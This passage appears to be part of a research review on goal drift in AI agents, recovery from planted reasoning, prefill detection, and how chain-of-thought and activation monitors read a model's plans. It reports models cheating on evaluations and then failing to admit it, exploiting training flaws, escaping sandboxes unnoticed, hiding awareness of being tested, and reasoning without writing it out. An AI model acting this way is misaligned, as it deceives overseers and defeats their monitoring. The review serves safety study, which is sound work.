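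In a harder version, the agent first pursues profit as a temporary means and has to return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a certain size. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and at worst left a few old ones unsold.

A longer profit phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision, but it also adds more examples of buying for profit. Arike and colleagues separated these two effects.

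- To test distance, they replaced the whole phase with one user message that repeated a single token until it was equally long. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and rose only slightly with length.
- To test imitation, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's messages and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless turns.

Distance alone therefore explains little. The second result is harder to interpret, because an agent that answers with more random strings can't trade, and this counts as maximum drift even though the agent hasn't adopted the profit goal. Models that copied the random strings more also tended to drift more in the original task, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

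They also swapped the records of the best model, Sonnet, and the worst, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record than when it continued its own. Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and Sonnet did far better than GPT-4o mini with either record.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

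Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran this kind of swap on newer models. They told the models to maximise profit, applied pressure towards protecting the environment, and measured drift at each step t as

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A(t) − B(t)) / T(t)

Here A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. If an agent has put 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3.

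Every newer model stayed at or near zero drift when working alone for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for ten more steps. The system prompt still told the agent to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

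GPT-5.1 was the most reliable across the trading tests. In one, the record contained 32 steps under a temporary emissions goal and ten more after the agent should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps. GPT-5-mini's success also depended on the prompt's wording, as it drifted when the prompt no longer said that the agent had to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held.

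Each of the predecessor's trades may add evidence against the instruction, like the persona examples in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment. But the successor inherits the portfolio as well as the record of trades. In the 32-step test, most models spent new money on profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt covers the whole budget. It is weaker evidence that the plan changed, because a model that buys the right stocks has recovered the goal from the prompt and has failed only to sell what its predecessor bought.

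Models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over a run that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Patients also leave the queue, so the predecessor's mistakes may disappear sooner.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the model's own record. After a model had maximised profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. Changing the stated goal is therefore enough to change the plan in some models, but in others the record has more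 influence.

How closely a model follows its system prompt doesn't explain this difference well. When a user message directly contradicted the prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models. Each condition had ten runs, and the main takeover test used a single drifted record, so the ranking of models could change with other records.

### Recovering from a planted thought

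In a reasoning problem, the question stays in the prompt, so a model can in principle discard a bad chain of thought and start again. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by planting text at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Their main experiments used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They planted four types of thought:

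- uninformative rambling, with nothing specific to the problem
- irrelevant reasoning, which solves a completely different problem
- misdirecting reasoning, which solves a slightly altered problem, such as finding p(6) instead of p(8)
- incorrect reasoning, which addresses the right problem but reaches a wrong answer

Yang and colleagues asked models whether an irrelevant thought addressed the given question, and the large models were almost always right. Incorrect thoughts were the hardest to identify. But when the researchers inserted the thoughts into the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every type. It fell most for irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, by as much as 92% of its original value.

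Larger models weren't always better at recovering from planted text. When the planted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the larger models were more likely to continue the planted line of thought.

In 28 of 30 examined failures that followed short irrelevant thoughts, the 70-billion-parameter model kept working on the irrelevant problem. In 29, it reconsidered at least once, but it checked only its current line of reasoning, not whether it was solving the right problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but accuracy was still at most about half its normal level.

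#### Why a later study found near-complete recovery

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They took correct chains of thought that the models had written themselves, cut each one at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and usually changed only the last step before the cut. The changes included a wrong step, a false fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued the chain eight times, and a problem counted as solved if at least five answers were right.

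The nine models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of them solved nearly all the problems after nearly every kind of change. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

The two studies used several of the same models, so newer training can't explain most of the gap. A more likely explanation is how much correct text remained. Yang and colleagues put the planted thought first, and some of these thoughts continued to a final answer. Von Recum and colleagues kept the model's own correct steps before the change and used only problems that every model had already solved.

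They also had models continue each other's altered reasoning. QwQ-32B solved 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model solved 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's, barely more than the 65% it solved with its own text. Here the success rate depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which had written the earlier part. In the trading task, by contrast, the predecessor's record pulled several capable models off course.

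The most consistently harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Normally, about 15% of sentences in these chains express doubt about the reasoning. The paraphrase removed many such expressions, and fewer than 8% of the sentences the models wrote next expressed doubt. Paraphrasing just the first tenth shortened the reasoning by about 60% in several models. After the other changes, doubt rose at first and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery could take much more text, though. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer, not counting the paragraph.

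### Guiding reasoning with short phrases

A few words at the start of a paragraph can guide a model's reasoning, because the opening does much to determine what follows. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACTS, a system in which a small controller model writes these openings for another model.

1. The controller reads the question, the reasoning so far and the share of the token budget that remains.
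2. It picks one of seven strategies: understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude.
3. It writes a short phrase to open the next paragraph, such as "Wait, let me verify" for checking.
4. The reasoning model, whose weights stay fixed, continues from that phrase.

The controller first learned from paragraph openings in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then from rewards. If b is the fraction of the budget left at the end, negative when the model has overspent, the reward is

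R = 1 + α · min(b, 0) for a correct answer, and R = −α · |b| for a wrong one

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.5 and ignored small deviations from the budget. A correct answer that exceeds the budget by 20% scores about 0.9. A wrong answer with 40% of the budget left scores about −0.2, which discourages the controller from saving tokens by stopping early.

The table compares two models with and without the controller on competition mathematics (MATH-500), a harder mathematics contest (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

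| Model and test | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with controller (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 57.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 51.3 | 60.0 | 37.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 38.9 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 97.2 | 95.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 76.0 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 58.8 | 58.6 | 31.5 |

The weaker model improved on the two harder tests. In one case, without guidance, it found the right answer, made an error while checking it, and switched to a wrong one after a long detour. With the controller, it checked the answer step by step and kept it.

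These phrases determine the kind of step that comes next, not its conclusion. The controller writes a new phrase for every paragraph, so the results don't show how long the effect of a single phrase lasts. Guidance also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. With a larger budget, the controller prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore more often, and the model's accuracy on science questions fell because it couldn't explore coherently. Xia and colleagues didn't test any reasoning model with more than 8 billion parameters.

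### Keeping the plan in a task list

Many agents keep their plan in separate text that the program repeatedly shows them. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and has a tool for writing notes. These notes can include requirements, failed approaches and a plan for the remaining work. The program stores them outside the conversation history and puts the active ones into later prompts. A plan mentioned only in an ordinary message could disappear when the program summarises the history.

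Other designs save more than notes. *OneDayAgent* (2026) splits a request into subtasks and saves the state of each, to keep goals from drifting as constraints accumulate. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes InfiAgent, which builds its context from a snapshot of the saved task state and a fixed number of recent actions. Such an agent might inherit less drift in the trading task because it would see fewer of its predecessor's trades, but it would still inherit the portfolio.

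In the NorthCUA system, a revised plan can replace the old one. This is cleaner than adding a correction further down because it removes outdated evidence, such as the old notes that misled an agent in Mouseli and Moayedi's file task. But the same arrangement also repeats a wrong entry in every prompt until someone corrects it.

Recent agents can depart from a written plan and still pursue the goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, while the program repeatedly condenses their context. None of the tested setups drifted from the game it had to build. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, while its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Nearly all the unplanned work served the goal, and it typically arose because someone had approved additions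 after the agent wrote its plan. These agents were continuing their own work, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a record that had already gone wrong.

### Text that the model does not take for its own

Tests with planted text rely on the model treating the text as its own. Tokens aren't labeled by author, but a model can still detect that a passage differs from what it would have written, perhaps through the kind of internal comparison that G. and Lindsey studied.

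Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often eight models noticed that someone else had written part of their text. They asked the models to make everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then argued for the other option in text planted in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or in an earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all its previous text, and recorded separately whether it had returned to its usual preference.

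Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the text was, and never flagged untouched text. Four of the eight models flagged almost nothing.

#### How the question changes the answer

In their standard question, Wang and colleagues told the model that someone might have inserted text and demanded an immediate answer. They compared this with three other versions on Opus 4.5, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on planted and untouched text, where guessing gives 50%. For planted reasoning that favoured the other option, the standard question gave 72%. Explaining how prefills work and what signs to look for raised this to 86%, and letting the model reason before answering raised it to 96%. Asking only whether the model had written every word gave lower accuracy than the standard question in every condition.

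A low detection rate may therefore mean only that the question didn't elicit what the model could detect. A warning at the start of the conversation also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. The warning made Opus 4.5 return to its usual preference more often, but in one condition the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 12%.

#### Noticing and resisting are different

In 28% of cases where the planted text opened the reply, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still went along with it. In 28% of cases where the text was in an earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. Across all eight models, detecting the planted text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated.

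Flagging and resistance also depended on different features of the text. The Claude models were much more likely to flag planted text after another model had rewritten it in its own style, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on resistance. All eight models resisted far more often when the text argued against their usual preference. A model can resist without recognising foreign text, by working out its preference again from the question.

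Some of the detection came from flaws in the test. In 97% of its explanations for flagging planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure, mostly the visible thinking tags that it rarely writes for casual questions. In longer coding transcripts, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Hidden formatting left by the testing software also affected the answers.

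#### What this means for prefilled tests

Safety researchers sometimes place a model partway through a harmful course of action and check whether it continues. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier turns in 88% of such cases. Wang and colleagues had no examples of the model behaving this way on its own, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own text. But if a model stops because it doesn't believe it wrote the earlier turns, the test is weak evidence of what it would do after reaching the same point by itself.

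A model's silence is also weak evidence that it can't detect replaced text. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue conversations with replaced turns, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 pointed out the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did so. But several other models could identify replaced turns better than chance when asked.

GPT-5.1 may therefore have recovered from inherited drift partly because GPT-4o-mini's messages didn't read like its own. The test with the rewritten system prompt avoids this problem because each model continued its own record, and GPT-5.1 switched goals there too. The false chains of thought in yes/no tasks were also foreign text, so those tests may understate how much a model relies on reasoning it wrote itself.

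### How text edits compare with activation edits

A planted sentence stays available to every later position until the program removes it, whereas a steering vector stops acting directly when the researcher switches it off. But a sentence's effect can fade while it remains in the text. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues checked the text right around each inserted sentence and found that the immediate plan shifted after 65% of handwritten insertions and 67% of those the model had generated at that point. Yet the handwritten insertions had little effect on the final blackmail rate, because the model often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

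Text can specify a change exactly, such as a new deadline or a different file, but its wording also brings in other information, as the paraphrases that reduced doubt show. An activation edit can leave the wording alone and vary in strength, but its vector may represent something other than what the researcher intended. The two methods also affect a paragraph's opening differently. The controller in ACTS sets the first words, whereas the weakest edits in Vitenko's experiments only made an opening such as "Wait" less likely.

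Anyone with the original transcript can find a text edit by comparing the two versions, and the model may detect it too. An activation edit changes no existing words. In Berg and Kaiser's sessions with empty responses, a reader would have found nothing in the text to explain the model's choice of zone.

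## What can a monitor learn about a plan from the text, and what does it miss?

A monitor is a person or program that watches a model's work for mistakes and unwanted behaviour. Developers often use a second language model, which reads the first model's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a plan, the other evidence includes the model's activations, which a monitor can examine with a probe.

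### One dessert, three ways to arrive at it

Suppose a user asks for a three-course menu for eight people, and the model ends by recommending lemon tart. It could have reached that recommendation in several ways.

- The model may have to work out the dessert in writing. The user sets a budget of £60, lists the price of every ingredient, and wants the best dessert that the remaining money will buy. Assume that this takes more steps in sequence than one forward pass allows. The model writes that the first two courses cost £46, which leaves £14, and that the tart costs £13.
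- The prompt may imply the dessert. The user mentions a bowl of lemons to use up, so the model can work out a lemon dessert whenever it needs to. It keeps lemon out of the first two courses to avoid repeating the flavour, but it writes nothing about dessert until it gets there.
- The model may write a plan that it doesn't use. It announces that it will compare three desserts and choose the cheapest, lists the prices, and recommends the tart, which happens to be the cheapest. It would have recommended the tart at any price.

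| How the model arrives at the tart | Reader of the text | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written sums | Can follow the totals to the choice | Finds a guess at best | Finds the tart once the totals point to it |
| Lemons in the prompt | Sees no plan for dessert before the last course | May find the tart or miss it | Probably finds it somewhere, with more false alarms |
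| Unused price comparison | Sees a plausible plan, but the wrong one | May find the tart before any prices appear | Finds both the tart and the prices, but not which one decides |

In the lemon example, the best place for a probe depends on the model. In the rhyming experiments, Gemma-3-27B copied information about the rhyme to the line break, while other models attended to the earlier rhyme word when they had to produce the rhyme. A model that attends to "lemons" only when it reaches the dessert may not represent a tart at the end of the prompt.

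Probing every position makes a miss less likely but a false alarm more likely. If a probe gives a false alarm at 0.1% of positions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-token response is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probe itself may also predict "tart" from "lemons", even if the model has no plan.

Probing can't show whether the model uses a price comparison it has written. The activations contain information about the prices because the prices are in the text, whether or not they affect the choice. To find out, the monitor has to change something, for example by making the tart the most expensive of the three. If the model still recommends the tart, the comparison didn't decide its choice.

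### The case for reading the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should read chains of thought and try to keep them readable. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations contributed to the paper.

A transformer can take only a limited number of dependent steps without writing. Models also learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues combine these points in their main argument, which is that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand that text by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property. They think many of the most severe harms would require this kind of reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but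 they leave open whether all of them would.

Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of this success comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much comes from habit. The difference matters because training could easily change a habit. A penalty for long reasoning, for instance, might teach a model to skip steps it used to write. The researchers also warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing. In the menu with the lemons, a monitor looking for a plan about dessert would find nothing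 suspicious, because the text shows no plan.

### Two mistakes about what the text means

Levy and colleagues agree that the written tokens help produce the answer, but argue against reading them as an explanation of how the model produced it. They trace that reading to two misconceptions, which they illustrate with the Catalan numbers.

The misconception of completeness is that the written steps are the whole computation. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 gets the next number as follows:

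1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

None of this arithmetic appears in the list. A reader can guess the rule but can't be sure of it, because other rules could give the same numbers. The version that writes only every second number gives the reader even less evidence, because its list is 1, 5, 42, without the 14 it needed for the last step.

The misconception of shared meaning is the mistaken belief that a model uses written symbols as a human reader would. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step, it subtracts 10 from every number on the list, applies the usual formula, and adds 10 to the result. It finally subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. The program works as well as the original, but anyone who reads its notes literally gets every intermediate number wrong. Similarly, a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could have a function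 in a model that differs from its English meaning.

These examples show what is possible but don't establish what language models actually do. For now, omissions are a greater concern for monitoring than private codes, because there is more evidence of them. Many experiments have found reasoning that leaves out something important, while private codes have been harder to find. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides information in ordinary-looking text. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on natural language may lead models to keep to its ordinary meanings, which is close to Korbak and colleagues' argument.

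### Influences missing from reasoning that the model needs

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the text includes whatever mattered most to the answer when a model can't reach that answer without writing. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid disease by choosing among ten conditions using a patient's age, sex, medical history and laboratory results.

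1. They kept cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately. For these cases, they count the reasoning as necessary.
2. They removed one item of information, such as the patient's sex, and sampled chains of thought with and without it, in batches of 1,000.
3. They compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis.
4. Another model read the chains and recorded whether each one used the item in its reasoning or only repeated it.

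If the model is right with probability p₁ when the item is present and p₀ when it is absent, the item must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, the share is at least 20%. In the thyroid task, the share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an item labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, but they often repeated all the patient's details at the start, so a monitor that only searched for the word "female" would have found it.

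Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the item could have affected the answer without going through the reasoning. They took chains written without the item and stopped each one where the answer had settled. They then added the item to the prompt, kept the chain's words and internal state unchanged, and had the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the item's total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning, like the unmentioned hints in Macar and colleagues' experiment, even though a reader can't see it in the text.

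The same could happen in the menu with written sums. The totals would be correct and necessary, but a slight preference for lemon might affect which desserts the model priced. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for, but they did not test this. Their tasks were harmless, their four models had at most 31 billion parameters, and their method gives shares across many responses without identifying which ones the item influenced.

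A model's written reasoning also doesn't always determine what it does next. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI's tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated in some runs. Some wrote almost no reasoning about the step that AISI flagged. Others considered whether an action would count as cheating and then did it anyway. Like the unused price comparison, that reasoning didn't determine the action, but it could still alert a monitor.

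### How much current models can do without writing

The menu example assumes that the model needs to write its sums down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

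AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems hard enough to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved would take the same student about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks to estimate the length of task that Astra can complete half the time without writing. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had put the limit at about three minutes.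 Redwood considered this enough for some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power. Astra's result makes that finding much less reassuring, although skill at mathematics may not carry over fully to planning.

#### Why the need to write is shrinking

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to how well a model predicts text after its initial training. The usual measure is perplexity, which for N tokens is

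perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

A model has lower perplexity when it gives the actual tokens in a text higher probabilities. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that some changes to the architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. It also notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which would let it take more steps before it has to write anything. Developers can therefore make models harder to monitor by making them better, even without training that rewards concealment.

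#### Control over the reasoning text

OpenAI also studied how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as an instruction to leave out a certain word. A low score suggests that a model would find it hard to disguise its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models scored below 10% when OpenAI first included this measure in its safety reports, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed 60.9%. AISI found a similar improvement, but recent models still had trouble leaving something out over tens of thousands of words.

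The two OpenAI studies differ on how reinforcement learning affects control. In the earlier study, training on tasks with checkable answers lowered control by more than a factor of ten in open-weight models. In the later one, both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could raise it. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

A high score also doesn't reliably show that a model is hard to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that those better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor, while those better at adding content or changing style were mostly easier to monitor. The Russian business publication Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. The tests include instructions about what to leave out, so they don't measure how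 often a model would leave something out unasked.

#### What monitors still catch

AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions, with models trying to leave simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

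Further training may also restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and does not require a monitor. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through training that shortened it. However, text that predicts the output well may not describe what caused it. In the menu example, "I will recommend lemon tart" would predict the output well without mentioning the lemons that led to the recommendation.

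### Translating activations into text

If a model doesn't write its plan down, a monitor can look for the plan in the activations. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, such as whether the model is planning a lemon tart. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study.

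1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new vector, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to bring ĥ as close to h as possible.

The description has to contain information about the activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. To shorten reasoning, Vitenko used a pair of models in the same way, but edited the description before the second model read it.

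Anthropic used the tool when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a blackmail scenario, the model refused to blackmail anyone and didn't mention in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of cases. In most of the 16, the model almost never wrote that it was being tested. As with the lemon dessert, the prompt supports the suspicion at every step, so the model doesn't need to write it down.

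A fluent description can still be wrong. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also add its own inferences. If an activation from the lemon prompt represents only a menu and some lemons, the verbalizer might write "a menu that will end with a lemon dessert". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

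The tool also describes one activation at a time, so describing every position of a 1,000-token response would take 1,000 runs of the verbalizer. Other methods need less compute, such as the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

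Anthropic has prioritized monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that improving, testing and deploying them has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading its text may catch less.

### Checking whether a plan is gone

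Suppose a researcher wants the model to stop planning a lemon dessert. A probe detects the plan at the last token of the prompt along a direction w, so the researcher removes that direction from the activation h:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

Multiplying both sides by w gives h′ · w = 0, so the subtraction guarantees that the probe finds nothing, whatever the model does next. The same activation may still represent the dessert along other directions, another position may hold a copy, and the word "lemons" is still in the prompt. Gemma3 27B, for example, could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues blocked only one of its two sources for the rhyme.

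A better check follows the model through the rest of the response.

1. Apply the edit and have the model write the menu many times.
2. Count how often it recommends a lemon dessert, and whether it still keeps lemon out of the first two courses.
3. Look for the plan at every later position with probes trained separately from the one behind the edit.
4. Repeat the test with random directions, to see how much any edit of that size changes the menu.
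5. Remove the lemons from the prompt as well. If the dessert disappears only then, the model was probably working it out again from the prompt.

More repetitions make it less likely that a monitor will miss the plan. If the plan reappears in 5% of responses, the chance that none of 20 responses contains it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 responses, that chance falls below 1%.

If the probes and the model's behaviour disagree, the behaviour is better evidence of whether the edit worked. A probe may find traces of lemon that no longer affect what the model writes, or find none in a model that still ends with the tart. The model's behaviour also needs checking after a sentence is deleted from its chain of thought, since Macar and colleagues found that some ideas came back even after being deleted several times. For an agent, the check has to include its saved notes, because the program may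 copy the old plan from them into a later prompt.
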